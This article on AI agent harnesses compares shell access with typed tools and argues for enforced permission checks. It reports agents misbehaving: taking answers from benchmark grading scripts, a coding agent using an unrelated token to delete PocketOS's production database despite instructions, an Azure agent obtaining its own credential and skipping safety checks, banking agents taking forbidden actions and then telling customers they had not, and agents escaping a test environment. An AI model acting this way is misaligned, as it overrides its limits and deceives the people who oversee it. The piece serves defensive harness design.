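An agent with a shell can build its own catalogue. In Mak and colleagues' version with saved tools, the instructions encouraged the agent to save useful steps as scripts and call them in later tasks. The agents created 75 tools and reused 42 of them in at least one later task. The most popular tool, a script that extracted text from files, appeared in 254 of the 960 APEX-Agents attempts. On TheAgentCompany, many of the tools the agents created replicated functions from the typed catalogue, such as reading chat messages.

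Saving tools didn't improve scores on either benchmark. On APEX-Agents, tasks in which the agent used a saved tool took 63,000 more tokens on average than the same tasks with bash alone. GPT-5.5's calls to saved tools also failed more often than its newly written code, mostly because the model supplied the wrong arguments. A strong model can rewrite a text-extraction script in a few lines, which may take less effort than finding an old one and working out how to use it.

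When Bechard and colleagues let Sonnet 4.6 save notes as well as scripts, the cost per task fell by 44% on ServiceNow's platform and 24% on ERPNext but rose slightly on GitLab. The success rate rose by 1.6 to 5.3 points, but these gains are uncertain because the agent ran through each set of tasks only once.

Most of what the agent saved was about pitfalls and field names, which it had learned by trial and error. On ERPNext, for instance, a field called `so_required` meant the opposite of what its name suggested. A model can't work out such facts by writing better code, so they are more worth saving than a script. The agent saved very little about GitLab, probably because the model already knew it well.

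### Different work and different models

The choice of interface mattered least in corporate law, where all five scored about the same. More flexible access to files doesn't help an agent that misunderstands a contract. Across APEX-Agents, agents that failed tended to omit a requirement, misapply a professional rule or give a wrong number, whichever interface they had.

The shell also gave agents new ways to cheat. While developing the experiment, Mak and colleagues found that agents with bash were taking answers from TheAgentCompany's public grading scripts, or reading the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of asking them. The researchers blocked access to the project's website and encrypted the coworkers' files before the final runs. Any shortcut they missed would inflate bash's results.

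Both of their models are strong, but the small Nemotron model in Fan and colleagues' ablation lost most of its successes without typed tools. Bechard and colleagues' results suggest that some smaller models can still do better in a terminal on business tasks. Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 46.1% of tasks with a terminal and 23.4% with the public catalogues, while Qwen3.6 27B succeeded in 54.5% with a terminal and 31.9% with the catalogues.

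Typed tools seemed to make up for some of Qwen's weakness. Its success rate was 30% lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's with a terminal but only 14% lower with the catalogues. Gemma's gap was similar in both setups, at 41% with a terminal and 37% with the catalogues. The catalogues' missing tools may also have lowered Gemini's success rate, which would make the smaller models look closer to it than they are.

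### Vercel's data agent

A much smaller test also spread the idea that agents need fewer tools. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* describes an internal agent called d0, which answers employees' questions about company data by writing database queries in SQL. The original had 17 tools, including ones for finding tables, planning a query and checking its syntax. The developers kept a tool for running SQL and replaced the others with a shell for reading the files that describe the data.

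Vercel compared the two versions on five queries. The old version answered four correctly and the new one answered all five, so the reported rise from 80% to 100% is a difference of one query. The average time fell from 275 seconds to 77. Much of that drop came from the query the old version failed, which took it 724 seconds, but the new version was still about 2.6 times as fast on the other four.

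Vercel adds that the change worked only because its data files were already clear and well organised. With poor documentation, the agent would just produce bad queries faster.

A later test on Vercel's own blog shows that bash isn't always enough. Goyal's *Testing if "bash is all you need"* compared agents that answered questions about a collection of GitHub issues and pull requests. An agent that queried a database with SQL answered every question correctly in the first round. One that searched 68,000 files with bash answered 52.7% correctly and cost more than six times as much. An agent with simple tools for searching and reading files answered 63.0% correctly.

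Some of the gap came from slow file operations and mistakes in the expected answers. It narrowed considerably once the developers fixed these, although Goyal doesn't give the new scores. An agent with both bash and SQL was the most reliable, because it often ran a query and checked the result against the files, but it used about twice as many tokens as SQL alone. Like Bechard and colleagues' API tool, SQL is a single tool that accepts a very wide range of requests. Vercel's d0 also kept its SQL tool, so its results don't show that bash alone would have been enough.

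### Choosing between them

Mak and colleagues recommend bash alone when an organisation can isolate whatever code the agent runs so that it can't damage other systems. They recommend restricted programs when security or compliance rules require a fixed tool catalogue. They warn that their advice about particular models may not apply to later versions.

Restricted programs mainly save money. They cost 8% to 47% less than direct calls in the four combinations of model and benchmark, but they clearly raised the score only for Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany. An organisation that needs a catalogue might gain more by adding missing operations and fields. But a completely general API tool would let the agent send any request its login permits, which a fixed catalogue is supposed to prevent.

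Office agents are also harder to isolate than coding agents. A coding agent can often work on a copy of a project, but an office agent has to send real messages and change real records. Running its shell in a sealed environment protects the computer, but not the services the agent can log in to.

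## Narrow tools and permission checks that prevent harmful actions

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The agent had instructions not to guess or run destructive commands, but it found an access token that allowed the deletion and used it. Instructions make a harmful action less likely, while an enforced check, such as a token with narrower permissions, makes the action fail even if the model attempts it. Such checks may not improve pass rates, and few experiments have measured how much harm they prevent. The evidence for them comes mostly from incidents like this one and from systems whose developers stopped relying on the prompt after something went wrong.

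### The permission behind the PocketOS deletion

According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it ran into a problem with a credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that held PocketOS's live data at the company's hosting provider, Railway.

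In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, says the agent found the token in a file unrelated to its task and deleted the volume with a single request to Railway's API. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete storage.

The permission at fault was the token's account-wide access. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, confirms the token had the broadest scope the company offers. Crane says Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

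Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes each cover one workspace, project or environment, so they limit where a token works more than what it can do there. A token limited to the staging environment should have prevented the deletion, but one for managing domains in production might still have been able to delete production storage.

Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. It also recovered PocketOS's data, after the company had restored a three-month-old backup.

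When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken. Its answer isn't reliable evidence of why it acted, but it suggests the rules were in its prompt. The rule it quoted about destructive commands referred only to git, so the written instructions didn't clearly cover deleting a volume. Crane concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing".

The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, puts more of the blame on PocketOS. It points out that Cursor asks for approval before every action through a third-party tool unless the user has allowlisted that tool, and it says the PocketOS team turned such protections off. Crane's post doesn't describe the company's approval settings.

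### Why a pass rate can miss the benefit

Let $q$ be the chance that a task causes serious harm, $L$ the loss when it does, and $b$ the share of such harm that a check prevents. If the check costs $c$ per task on average, including delays and blocked work, it pays for itself when

$$q\,b\,L > c.$$

Suppose one task in 10,000 destroys a database that costs $100,000 to rebuild, and a check prevents 90% of these losses. The check saves an average of $9 per task. But even if every destroyed database counted as a failed task, the check would raise the pass rate by less than 0.01 percentage points.

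A benchmark would probably miss the harm. A run of 500 tasks has about a 5% chance of including even one such loss. A run with no losses would rule out only rates above roughly 0.6%, which is 60 times the rate in this example. Some benchmarks also wouldn't count the loss as a failure, as Rahman and colleagues' case of the deleted experiment showed.

### Four checks before an action

A harness can run several checks between the model's request and the action. Suppose an agent tries to change a database setting in a project file.

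The harness first checks that the file is in a folder the agent may use, as Fan and colleagues' harness does. Limits on reading matter as much as limits on writing, because an agent can't use a credential it can't read. In the PocketOS case, a limit on reading would have helped only if the file containing the token was outside the folders the task needed.

It then checks that the agent has read the current version of the file, which prevents an edit based on a guess or an old copy. Similarly, a tool for deleting storage volumes could require the agent to look up which environment a volume serves before deleting it. The PocketOS agent assumed that the deletion would affect only staging and never checked.

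The system then allows the action, asks a person to approve it or denies it. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, part of the documentation for an agent that looks after cloud services, suggests allowing safe read-only tools, requiring a person's approval for specific tools and denying dangerous ones everywhere. A rule about a whole tool can't distinguish a harmless use from a harmful one. Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* describes small checks for this purpose, which run before a call and can examine its arguments.

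Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, describes an "ask" rule for a personal assistant. The harness assumes a tool can change data unless its definition marks it as read-only, so a new tool needs approval by default. The harness holds any call to a tool that can change data until the user confirms it. The approval covers only that exact call and expires after ten minutes. Lambert says this kind of control would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, but that is true only if the agent had no other way to send the request.

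The last check limits the credential's lifetime and scope. A short-lived credential is useless to anyone who finds it after it expires, whereas the PocketOS token was long-lived and stored on a developer's machine. The scope also has to be narrow, because even a one-hour, account-wide token could have deleted the database before it expired.

### An approval that goes out of date

*The best thing I did for my agents was make their tools boring* (Saxton, 2026) describes narrow tools for a home computer system. One agent manages containers, which are packaged programs that run separately from one another. Saxton replaced its shell with a few typed tools, including one that updates a service.

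The update tool takes the name of the service and the version that Saxton approved. Suppose Saxton approves the agent's request to update a photo library to version 2.4.1, but version 2.5.0 comes out before the agent acts. An ordinary update command might install the new version, which nobody has approved. Saxton's tool first checks the available version and stops if it differs from the approved one.

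Programmers call this compare-and-set, and databases use it to stop one user from overwriting another's change. Fan and colleagues' harness applies the same idea when it compares a file's fingerprint before an edit. Both checks test only whether the facts behind the decision still hold, not whether the change is good.

Saxton's tool also checks a policy file, which lists services that no agent may touch and a longer set that agents may not update. The first version of this check compared only names, so it could miss a request that used a container's identifier instead. The tool now looks up the container's standard name before checking the list. If the file is missing or damaged, the tool refuses every request, whereas treating a missing list as empty would allow them all.

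After an update, the tool checks and reports the state of the service instead of relying on the update command's exit code. Otherwise, the agent might report success when the service had failed to start.

The drawbacks are an extra read before each change, an extra lookup, and a policy file that needs its own tests. Saxton's evidence is one person's experience with one home system and includes no count of prevented mistakes. The version check is still convincing because its benefit follows directly from how it works.

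### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft faced the same problem on a larger scale with Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering), which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. In August 2026, two Microsoft engineers, Mehta and Agarwal, described the redesign in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*.

Several incidents during development and use led to the changes. The agent obtained its own credential after the one it was using expired, sent a test image to an outside service, and saved a customer's secret in its memory. No attacker was involved in these incidents. In each case, the agent was trying to complete its work or be careful, and the surrounding software allowed an unsafe step.

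In a fourth incident, the agent had instructions to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. A logging service failed after the third check. The agent should have stopped, but it relied on an earlier case that looked similar and shut the machine down. A typed tool that required the results of all five checks would have helped, but a narrower credential would not have, because the agent had permission to shut the machine down.

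The engineers moved most of the controls into the runtime, the software that runs the agent, where the model can't change them.

| Concern | Control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | The agent's code runs in its own small virtual machine, apart from the software that sets policy | In use |
| Sending data out | The network blocks every destination that isn't approved | In use |
| Credentials | A separate service adds a credential to each approved request, so the agent's code never holds it | In use |
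| Secrets in results | A filter removes them before the model sees the text | Internal pilot |
| Different users | The user's role determines which tools, memory and credentials are available | In use |
| Changes to live systems | Reads run automatically, writes wait for approval and deletions fail | In use |

Each credential works for one tool call, one destination and one operation. If an agent is approved to push a change to one branch of a code project, it can't use the credential for that request to administer the project or access another project.

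People still review changes to live systems. In an example from Microsoft's guide to user roles, an engineer asks for a fix, the agent drafts a plan, an administrator approves it and the agent carries it out. This separates the person who asks from the person who authorises, as many organisations do for human staff. The product's security documentation describes an Autonomous mode, in which the agent makes changes directly, using its own permissions.

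Mehta and Agarwal consider requiring approval for every write safe but crude, because it treats restarting a spare test machine the same as shutting down a critical one. They are building a separate guard that scores each action by what it does, what it affects and how current the evidence is. Low-risk actions would run automatically, and the rest would need a person's approval. The guard is the least settled part of their design, because the score is a judgment that can be wrong. They report no rates of harm before or after the redesign, so the article describes their engineering decisions but doesn't show that those decisions reduced harm.

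### An experiment with banking rules

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) reports a controlled test of whether the harness changes how often a model breaks rules. Each of four open models handled 156 customer cases for a simulated bank in each of five harnesses, for 3,120 attempts in all. The bank's manual covered topics such as refunds, identity checks and the right to withdraw from a loan. A case counted as correct if the agent took every required action and no forbidden ones.

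The table shows the two models with the largest and smallest differences between harnesses.

| Harness | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | All four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank runs the lookups, model makes one decision | 91.7% | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| Ordinary agent loop, full manual in the prompt | 89.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Same loop, manual available only by search | 82.1% | 87.8% | 87.3% |
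| Same loop, long customer history added | 88.5% | 87.8% | 88.5% |
| Same loop, second copy of the model reviews each action | 93.6% | 89.7% | 92.1% |

The Qwen model's results ranged from 82.1% to 93.6% across harnesses, a difference of 18 cases, while the DeepSeek model's varied by only three cases. This is weak evidence that the harness matters for some models and not for others. A test of whether the harness effect differs between models gave $p = 0.07$. If the effect were the same for all four models, chance would produce differences at least this large about 7% of the time.

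Much of the range in Qwen's results also came from whether the model could see the rules, which has little to do with blocking bad actions. Compared with the ordinary loop, Qwen got 12 fewer cases right when it could read the manual only by searching it, and six more when a reviewer was added.

Across all four models, the reviewer reduced the number of attempts with a violation from 60 to 40 out of 624. Omissions of required actions fell only from 10 to 9. Runs with the reviewer used about 1.8 times as much input text. The reviewer can block an action, but it is another copy of the model and can make the same mistakes. The agents were right 66.7% of the time, with or without the reviewer, on the rule that gives customers 14 days to withdraw from a loan.

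None of the five harnesses enforced the bank's rules in code, so a forbidden action always succeeded unless the reviewer stopped it. Huyut suggests using ordinary code for rules that depend on dates. The simulation was set on October 26, 2026, which was the last permitted day for a customer who signed on October 12 and a day late for one who signed on October 11. A withdrawal tool could read the signing date from the bank's records, count the days and refuse the late request every time.

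Of the 287 attempts with a violation, 154 involved withdrawals that the manual didn't permit, and another 56 involved refunds after a 13-month limit. Two checks in code might have prevented up to 73% of these violations. Nobody has tested this, and such checks work only for rules that can be written exactly in code.

The experiment also shows why a check should examine the action instead of the agent's message. In 75 of the 287 attempts with a violation, the agent took an action and then told the customer it had not. Typically, it processed a late withdrawal and then said the deadline had passed. The customer's second message came from a script that assumed a refusal, which may have encouraged these denials.

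Huyut tested models of moderate size with extended reasoning turned off, so stronger models might handle the dates better. Other comparisons, including ShellBench, have found that the harness has a small effect on safety on average. Huyut cites a study by Gringras in which the harness explained 0.5% of the variation in measured safety. But general-purpose harnesses mostly leave the model free to act, so these results are weak evidence about a harness that makes particular actions impossible.

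### What the checks cost and where they stop

Checks also block useful work. Mak and colleagues' fixed tool catalogue lowered scores, probably because it lacked some operations. Huyut's reviewer didn't make agents omit more required actions, but Huyut cites a study in which a model reviewing its own mathematics rejected 35% of correct answers. A precise check such as Saxton's interferes less with useful work because it refuses an action only when a stated fact has changed and gives the agent a reason it can act on.

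If a person has to approve every tool call, they are still doing much of the work, because an agent may make hundreds of calls during one incident. In the earlier example, where a check was worth $9 per task, nine approvals that each took a minute of a $60-an-hour employee's time would cancel the whole benefit. People may also start approving calls without reading them, or put a tool on an allowlist to stop the prompts. Neither Microsoft nor Lambert measured how often this happens.

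Designers can reduce the number of approval prompts. Lambert's assistant groups up to six calls of the same kind into one request, and Microsoft wants to reserve approval for risky actions. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is another approach, which requires no attention unless something goes wrong. It helps only if someone notices the deletion in time, and it can't undo other actions, such as sending a message.

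Lists of forbidden commands are a weaker safeguard. A sample check in Microsoft's guide to creating hooks looks for three patterns, including forced deletion of a folder, but none would match the request that deleted PocketOS's data. The check also runs after the tool call, so it can withhold the result but can't reverse the action. Longer lists have the same flaw as Rahman and colleagues' pattern search, because whoever writes them must anticipate every harmful command. A list of permitted actions is safer because it blocks anything not listed, although it also blocks more legitimate work.

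Every check depends on isolating the agent from other ways to take the same action, because a typed tool's limits do little if the agent also has a shell and a suitable credential. Railway's website had a delay that its API lacked, and Microsoft has had to close gaps where a block on one tool didn't cover the same action elsewhere. Rules are most reliably enforced in the system that carries out the action, because every request has to pass through it. Isolation can also fail. According to *Agent harness engineering* (2026), an article from the software company Red Hat, AI agents under evaluation at a leading laboratory escaped their test environment in July 2026 and compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

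### Why stronger models still need them

A more capable model should make fewer mistakes, so some checks become less necessary, such as Claude Code's rule about reading a file before editing it. But a limit on deleting production data caps the damage a mistake can do, however capable the model is.

Better models also tend to get more freedom. If a new model makes a harmful mistake one tenth as often per action but takes 20 times as many actions without supervision, the number of harmful mistakes doubles. Mehta and Agarwal expect models to take more actions without review.

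Serious accidents have continued with newer models. In March 2026, Nolan reported in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that an engineer had lost a database while using Claude Code to update a website. Crane's agent was running what Crane called the best model the industry sold. Three months later, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data, according to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). In September, Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds (Fadilpašić, *'I broke something'*, 2026). These reports can't show whether accidents per task are becoming more or less common, because nobody has counted the tasks that went well.

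However capable a model is, it can't work out some necessary facts from its training, such as whether a new version came out a minute after the user approved the old one, or whether an administrator has withdrawn someone's authority. It could look these things up, and a stronger model might do so more often, but a tool that performs the lookup itself does so every time.
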